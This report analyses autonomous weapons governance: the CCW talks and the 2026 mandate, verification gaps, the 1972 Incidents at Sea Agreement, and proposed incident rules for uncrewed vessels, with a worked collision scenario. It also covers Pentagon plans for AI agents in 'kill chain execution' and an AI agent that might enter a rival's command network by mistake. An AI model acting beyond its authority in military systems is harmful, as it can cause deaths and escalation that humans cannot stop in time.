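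The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not risk attacking the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A tank is always military, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by the afternoon. These limits would protect civilians in war but do little about the frigate's gun, because a rival's patrol aircraft is also military by nature and the gun is programmed to recognise the aircraft, not its crew.

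Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm this law is meant to prevent. The United States says much of the remaining work concerns how the law applies. In September the United States asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings and specialist subgroups, and suggested that states voluntarily exchange information on how they meet their obligations. India says that countries face different threats and should not stigmatise a technology that also has peaceful uses.

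Their case against haste has some force, because delegates needed more than a decade just to agree on a working definition. Their case is weaker on human control. If each state chooses its own form of control, as Russia proposes, two rivals could both claim to follow the rule even if one has a person order every shot and the other only has people monitor the weapon on a screen.

Washington also sought flexibility on how people should exercise judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

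### The review conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The proposal failed, and countries instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, and advocacy groups singled out Russia for obstructing that week's talks.

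The main dispute over the mandate was about its verb. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that some delegations refused to accept "negotiate" and that the conference's president said the parties had agreed on "develop" instead. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, used "elaborate" when describing the mandate in English. "Develop" and "elaborate" probably refer to the same word in the mandate, since RTS broadcasts in French and *élaborer* can mean either.

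According to Anews, the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and will advise governments on whether to make it legally binding, for instance as a new CCW protocol. This is a step forward, because its previous task was to formulate elements of an instrument. The word "elaborate" in the new mandate does not rule out a treaty. A UN committee set up to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime produced one in 2024, but the General Assembly had decided from the outset that the result would be a convention. The CCW parties have left that decision until the end, when any of them can still refuse.

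Nakamitsu called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. She acknowledged that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

Supporters of a treaty could take the issue to the General Assembly, which could start negotiations by majority vote, or a group of states could write a treaty on their own, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. Either route would avoid the consensus rule, but Russia and the United States could stay out. A treaty without them could still influence opinion and its members' conduct, but it would do much less about accidents between the forces most likely to have large numbers of autonomous weapons.

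### Is there any provision for verification?

The December draft provided for no inspections, no obligation to share records with another state and no international body to examine incidents. It encouraged states to exchange information voluntarily on how they conduct legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It also required states to maintain "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that might involve violations of humanitarian law.

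Such an investigation would not have to satisfy anyone abroad. For example, India's inquiry into the BrahMos launch was internal, and Pakistan rejected its findings. The draft's duty to investigate might not have applied to a similar accident with an autonomous weapon, because a missile that strays across a border in peacetime does not necessarily violate the law of war.

The chair's summary of the final text mentions no verification between states either. In the UN transcript, France's delegate lists "verification measures" among the text's contents, but this may be a translation error. The French word *contrôle* can mean checking or control, and the phrase appears in the list where the chair's summary has human control. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. That would exclude the kind of software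 inspection a verification system might need.

The group could add verification by 2028, since nothing reported about the new mandate forbids it. But it would first have to agree on what inspectors should check. The text does not require a person to order every attack, so a sealed record showing that nobody gave an order would not by itself prove a violation. Inspectors might instead have to judge whether the officers had set suitable limits on time, area and targets, which is harder to turn into a yes-or-no test.

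### Weapons on watch in peacetime

Humanitarian law applies to armed conflict, as the December draft states, but the frigate in the strait is on a routine patrol and the two countries are at peace. Its rules on choosing targets would therefore not normally apply before the gun fires, and lawyers disagree about whether a single mistaken shot is enough to start an armed conflict. The rival would have stronger grounds to complain under the UN Charter, which restricts the use of force between states, or under the law of the sea.

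The December draft covered those rules at least in principle, because it required human judgement and control to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law). Human Rights Watch reports that the September text refers only to humanitarian law. For weapons on watch in peacetime, this cut may matter more than the loss of the four technical terms, because it removes the link between human control and the law that would govern the frigate's mistake.

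Some of the measures would still help indirectly. Armed forces test weapons, train crews and conduct legal reviews before a war, and a display that makes a tracking fault easier to notice is useful whether or not fighting has begun. The December draft's limits on the duration, area and number of autonomous attacks could also restrain an accidental exchange, although their purpose is to keep attacks lawful and protect civilians. If each side had ten weapons nearby, and each weapon could fire twice before a person had to renew its permission, the exchange would stop after at most 40 shots unless people chose to continue it.

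But the December draft has no rules on when a ship should switch its gun to automatic mode near a rival's aircraft, or on how quickly a government should report a mistaken shot. Its definition requires a weapon, so it also leaves out the computers that issue missile warnings and would not cover the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983.

The General Assembly's discussions extend beyond armed conflict. In May 2025 the Assembly held two days of informal consultations in New York, attended by 96 states. According to Bruun and colleagues, many participants welcomed the chance to discuss autonomous weapons in policing and the risk that armed groups might acquire them. Both issues can arise in peacetime, but neither involves two navies watching each other with their defences switched on. Most states also wanted the New York meetings to complement the work in Geneva rather than replace it.

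## Agreements to keep accidents from escalating

The Geneva draft has no rules on how rival forces should behave near each other in peacetime. The American and Soviet navies agreed on such rules in 1972. Diplomats call them confidence-building measures, a term that covers exchanges of information, rules of conduct and communication channels meant to reduce misreading between rivals. These measures limit what a state's forces do near the other side, but not which weapons it may own.

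### How the Incidents at Sea Agreement worked

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships shadowed and sometimes bumped each other, and aircraft made mock attacks on the other side's ships. Pedrozo (2012) recounts in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* that in May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes of the American carrier USS Essex, killing its whole crew. The United States had proposed talks that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. According to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the lack of political attention helped naval staffs finish the negotiations in only two nine-day sessions. The US Navy secretary and the Soviet navy's commander signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

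The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), a standing instruction to American commanders, explains the rules in their later form. Ships must stay clear of each other and not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships and aircraft. They may not shine searchlights into a ship's bridge or deliberately jam its communications. Aircraft may not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. The rules apply only outside territorial waters and cover submarines only when they are on the surface. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side also gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

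The two navies share a code of signals for announcing what a ship is about to do. A captain can send these signals by flags, flashing light or radio, or speak plain English on a common radio channel.

An American commander who suspects a violation promptly reports it, with the positions, courses and speeds of the ships and any signals they exchanged. The head of the US Navy can then raise it with the Russian naval attaché in Washington. The instruction specifies that these exchanges "are not diplomatic protests", so officers can complain to each other without starting a diplomatic dispute. A detailed report follows within 15 working days, preferably with narrated video. If the complaint is that a ship aimed its guns, the video should show them moving.

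Delegations from both navies meet once a year to review incidents. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) quotes Navy Secretary John Lehman's 1983 account of how this worked. When a form of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". When the Soviets complained about how American fighters closed in on their bombers, the Americans changed their procedures.

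These rules might have helped the frigate whose gun shot down a patrol aircraft, because the rival's pilots would have had to approach with caution. But the negotiators of 1972 assumed that people would be aiming the weapons. A gun in automatic mode may turn to follow an aircraft, and the pilot could see this as the aiming that the rules forbid.

In 1989 the two countries signed a companion agreement on dangerous military activities, which also covers forces on land and in territorial waters. It addresses accidental entry into the other country's territory and hazardous interference with its command networks. The second provision could apply to an AI agent that entered a rival's command network by mistake, but the agreement binds only the United States and Russia.

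### Did it reduce incidents?

Two years after the agreement took effect, the number of incidents had fallen from 100 to 40 a year. Pedrozo gives this figure second-hand, from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and the true decline may have been larger, because the agreement gave commanders a new reason to report incidents. Pedrozo also points to the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident.

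Other things could explain the decline. Relations were improving in 1972, and both governments may have told their captains to act with more restraint. Both navies also wanted free access to the oceans, although they had wanted it in 1968 too. New international collision rules took effect only in July 1977, too late to explain the early fall. Governments also tend to negotiate after unusually bad years, which are usually followed by some improvement even without an agreement.

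The best test came when relations soured again. In April 1980, months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days around the USS Harlan County, a landing ship observing exercises in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, but a Pentagon lawyer argued that the review was the place to seek redress. The Americans went to Moscow in May as planned, though they declined the lavish outings of earlier years.

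In 1985 Lehman still judged the frequency of incidents "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". The improvement had outlasted the good relations that might have caused it, which suggests that the agreement made some difference. The reviews continued for decades. MilitarySpot's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual Consultations* (2021) reported one in Moscow in May 2021, nine months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

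The agreement did not end the incidents. According to a review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, the book lists over 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972. Horowitz concludes that the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". That seems fair, because nobody knows how many of the avoided collisions would have led to conflict.

The record with China is more discouraging. The United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998 and rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft in 2014, yet incidents continued. Pedrozo, who advised the American side on the 1998 agreement, opposed making an agreement with China like the 1972 one with the Soviet Union. He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on freedom of navigation, whereas China objected to any American military surveys off its coast. If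 he is right, many of these incidents were attempts to drive the American ships away. Rules of conduct help much less when one side is using the danger of a collision to get its way than when both sides want to avoid one.

### A version for autonomous systems

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). A human captain can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but an autonomous vessel will follow its programming even in situations its designers never imagined. Horowitz and Scharre therefore want rivals to agree beforehand on how such machines should behave near each other. The table lists the measures they discuss, with an assessment of what a rival could check.

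| Measure | What a state would do | What a rival could check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of conduct | Program its vessels and aircraft to follow agreed rules, such as a minimum distance | Whether they follow the rules, by watching them | A state may gain from breaking the rules |
| Notice | Announce deployments in disputed areas | Whether the announced vessels appear | It reveals where forces will be |
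| Marking | Show a machine's level of autonomy with lights, paint, flags or a radio broadcast | Only that the mark is there | The mode can change, and the mark can be false |
| Off-limits areas | Keep autonomous systems out of agreed zones | Whether an uncrewed vessel enters, but not whether it is autonomous | The riskiest areas are often those the states both claim |
| Consultation | Answer questions and explain incidents, perhaps on a hotline | That someone answers, but not that the answer is true | Officers may not answer in a crisis |

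Rules of conduct are the easiest to check. Marking is the weakest measure, because even a system's own operators can misunderstand its mode, as happened with the Patriot missile system in 2003. Off-limits areas would be easier to check if states kept all uncrewed vessels out of them.

A state could also declare on its own that its autonomous vessels will fire only if someone fires on them. If every state did this and the software worked, no vessel would fire first. In the branching model, firing back only after a hit also made an accidental exchange die out. But the rule would not restrain a vessel whose software falsely detected an attack.

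States will drop such a rule if it puts them at too great a disadvantage. In the First World War, submarines had to surface to follow the old rules on attacking ships, which exposed them to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. A drone that lets its opponent shoot first takes a similar risk, though losing it would hurt its owner less than losing a submarine.

Horowitz's 2026 version puts more weight on sharing information. He describes a forum in which states would tell each other about deploying military systems "with machine-learning attributes". He expects it to work best in peacetime and accepts that states would remain unsure how autonomous a rival's system was. The phrase "machine-learning attributes" would leave out a Phalanx, which does not learn, but could also cover too much, since Horowitz expects nearly all systems to include AI. A better rule would require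 notice of any uncrewed vessel or weapon that can steer towards others or fire without an order.

### A collision between two uncrewed vessels

Suppose two rival states, one north and one south of a strait, have agreed on rules for uncrewed boats that steer themselves. Each state gives three days' notice of patrols. The boats show a special light, start to turn away when an approaching vessel is 500 metres off, and do not classify a collision as an attack. After an accident, the two navies must talk within 30 minutes and pull back similar boats. They exchange written reports within 15 working days.

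On a Thursday night, two of these boats approach head-on at about 20 knots each, or 10 metres per second.

| Time | What happens | What each side can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Both navies announce their patrols | Where to expect the other's boats |
| Thursday, 02:10:00 | The boats are 2 kilometres apart | The lights indicate that neither has a crew |
| 02:11:15 | At 500 metres the northern boat turns right and the southern boat turns left, towards the same side | Both navies' radars record the turns |
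| 02:11:40 | The boats collide and the southern one sinks | Neither boat fired |
| 02:30 | The southern duty officer telephones, and his northern counterpart says nobody ordered a collision | The other navy is answering |
| 03:00 | Both navies pull back their remaining boats | Radar confirms the withdrawal |
| Within 15 working days | They exchange tracks and video | The southern boat turned the wrong way |
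| The next annual review | They agree to start turning at 2 kilometres | Whether the other side will change its rules |

The boats closed at 20 metres per second, so a person watching had 25 seconds to intervene once the boats began to turn. Starting the turn at 2 kilometres would allow 100 seconds.

At 03:00 nobody knows why the boats collided, and the southern government cannot rule out that its rival caused the collision on purpose. But the northern boat was where its navy had said it would be, and it turned right, as the international collision rules require when two vessels meet head-on. The northern navy has also pulled back for the night. This is stronger evidence than a telephone call, because the navy gives up its patrol and radar can confirm the withdrawal.

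Southern engineers might later find that their software had turned the boat left to avoid an obstacle that did not exist. They could fix the software without showing anyone the code. Their navy might prefer never to admit the error, but the recorded tracks would still show which boat turned the wrong way.

The sunken boat could cause another dispute, since the northern navy might want to raise it and study its electronics. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016 and returned it five days later. An agreement should therefore specify who may recover a wreck.

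If the northern boat had fired by mistake instead of colliding, a rule allowing boats to fire when fired upon would have let the southern boat shoot back long before anyone telephoned. The call and the withdrawal could then only have stopped the fighting from spreading. To prevent return fire, the rules would have to require a person's order to shoot, even after a boat had been hit.

### Declarations, summits and a new channel

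The widest existing commitment is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines that the United States launched in 2023 and sixty countries have endorsed. Kimball (2026) notes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that an early version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the published version does not. He adds that efforts to promote the declaration have stalled under the second Trump administration.

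States have made separate pledges on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, lists commitments or statements of support from seven nuclear-armed states, but none from Israel or North Korea. Getto (2026) writes in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* that the Trump administration rolled back the agreement with China. But that same month, May 2026, the administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions.

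The American wording is broader than the joint statement with China, because "informing" a decision can include missile warning. But that wording would not have prevented the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when people were already in the loop. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put the principle of human control into practice.

Support for broader rules has weakened. A series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023, where China endorsed the joint declaration. More than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, backed the next declaration in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed, according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The United States, China, Russia and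 Israel refused. The agreement could still shape the signatories' forces, but it would not cover an encounter between American and Chinese drones.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents. The idea has had some support in the Chinese military, where Senior Colonel Zhou Bo called in 2020 for confidence-building measures on military AI, citing the 1972 agreement. For an accident at sea, the channel would need to reach, at any hour, a duty officer who could quickly find out what a particular vessel had done. A channel between diplomats or technology officials might be useful for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face but too slow for a collision. The channel would also need to cover older automatic weapons, which the two sides may not think of as AI.

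### National rules as restraint

A government can also restrain its own weapons without waiting for a rival to agree. The main American example is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. Besides the rules on testing and unintended engagements described earlier, it requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else to stop or ask an operator before continuing. This requirement could prevent a runaway exchange even if the other side had no such rule. Although the directive is public, a rival cannot see whether a given weapon complies with it.

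Such rules are also easy for a government to change. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, according to Hiebert. It envisaged AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. The directive evidently remained in force at first, since the president did not order an update until June. But the pressure is towards faster deployment, so a rival planning years ahead would be unwise to rely on the current wording.

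A supplier can also set limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to license them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. It said it would not license them for such weapons until it could ensure that the weapons would not misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from doing business with military contractors, and allowed six months to remove its models. Hiebert reports that legal experts expected the government's case to fail in court. Hours after the designation, American forces reportedly used Claude for intelligence assessments and strike planning in Iran.

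The dispute shows that one supplier's refusal does little to restrain a military that has alternatives. OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon the same day. OpenAI's national security chief said its models would run only in the cloud, so nobody could build them directly into weapons. That would stop a drone from running such a model after losing its radio link, but the drone could still receive a target chosen by a model in a data centre.

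The directive's testing rules address the same concern about misfires that Anthropic has. But one can reasonably argue that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how armed forces fight. Neither company's terms affect a Phalanx or a Patriot battery, which do not use language models to decide when to fire.

### Would these measures hold in a crisis?

Sceptics are largely right that nobody can check the nuclear pledges or the marks that show a machine's mode. Promises about distances, off-limits areas and withdrawals are much easier to check, because a navy can photograph a violation and complain the same day. But China's disputes with the United States show that a determined state will carry on even when its violations are seen.

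Hotlines often go unused. India did not use its hotline to Pakistan after the BrahMos launch. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. The 1972 agreement partly avoids this problem by making reports and annual meetings routine, so contact after an incident is not an extraordinary political step.

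A fixed deadline for calling would make a call slightly better evidence of an accident, but it would also make silence much stronger evidence of a deliberate attack. In the earlier example of a missile that lands during a crisis, the injured government put the chance of an accident at 47% before hearing from the other side. Suppose a deadline raises the share of genuine accidents followed by a prompt call from 80% to 95%, while 40% of deliberate attackers still call to deceive. A call then raises the estimate to 68%, compared with 64% without a deadline, and silence lowers it to 7%, compared with 23%. A state whose communications failed after an accident would therefore be much more strongly suspected of a deliberate attack, so the agreement would need a backup line and regular tests of both lines.

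Pedrozo raises a different problem: an agreement between navies covers only naval vessels. Between 2005 and 2009 most Chinese interference with American ships came from civilian agencies, and cargo ships and fishing boats also took part. A state could likewise put its drones under a coast guard or a contractor. The rules would have to cover every uncrewed vessel that a government directs, whoever owns it.

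Supporters of a ban may also worry that rules of conduct would make autonomous weapons respectable. Pedrozo similarly argues that the 1972 agreement raised the prestige of the Soviet fleet and that a similar agreement with China would do the same for China's. Governments that oppose a treaty could also offer such rules as a substitute, much as the United States proposed a code of conduct in 2021. But setting a minimum distance for a weapon does not imply that the weapon is lawful. Negotiators could apply the rule to all uncrewed vessels and state that it does not affect talks on a ban.

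Unlike the verification schemes, these measures work within hours and need no access to software. A duty officer can telephone within half an hour and order boats to withdraw that night, and the other side can watch them go. Calls and withdrawal orders cannot help during an exchange that lasts seconds. Only the distances and firing rules already in place at the first shot can slow it down.
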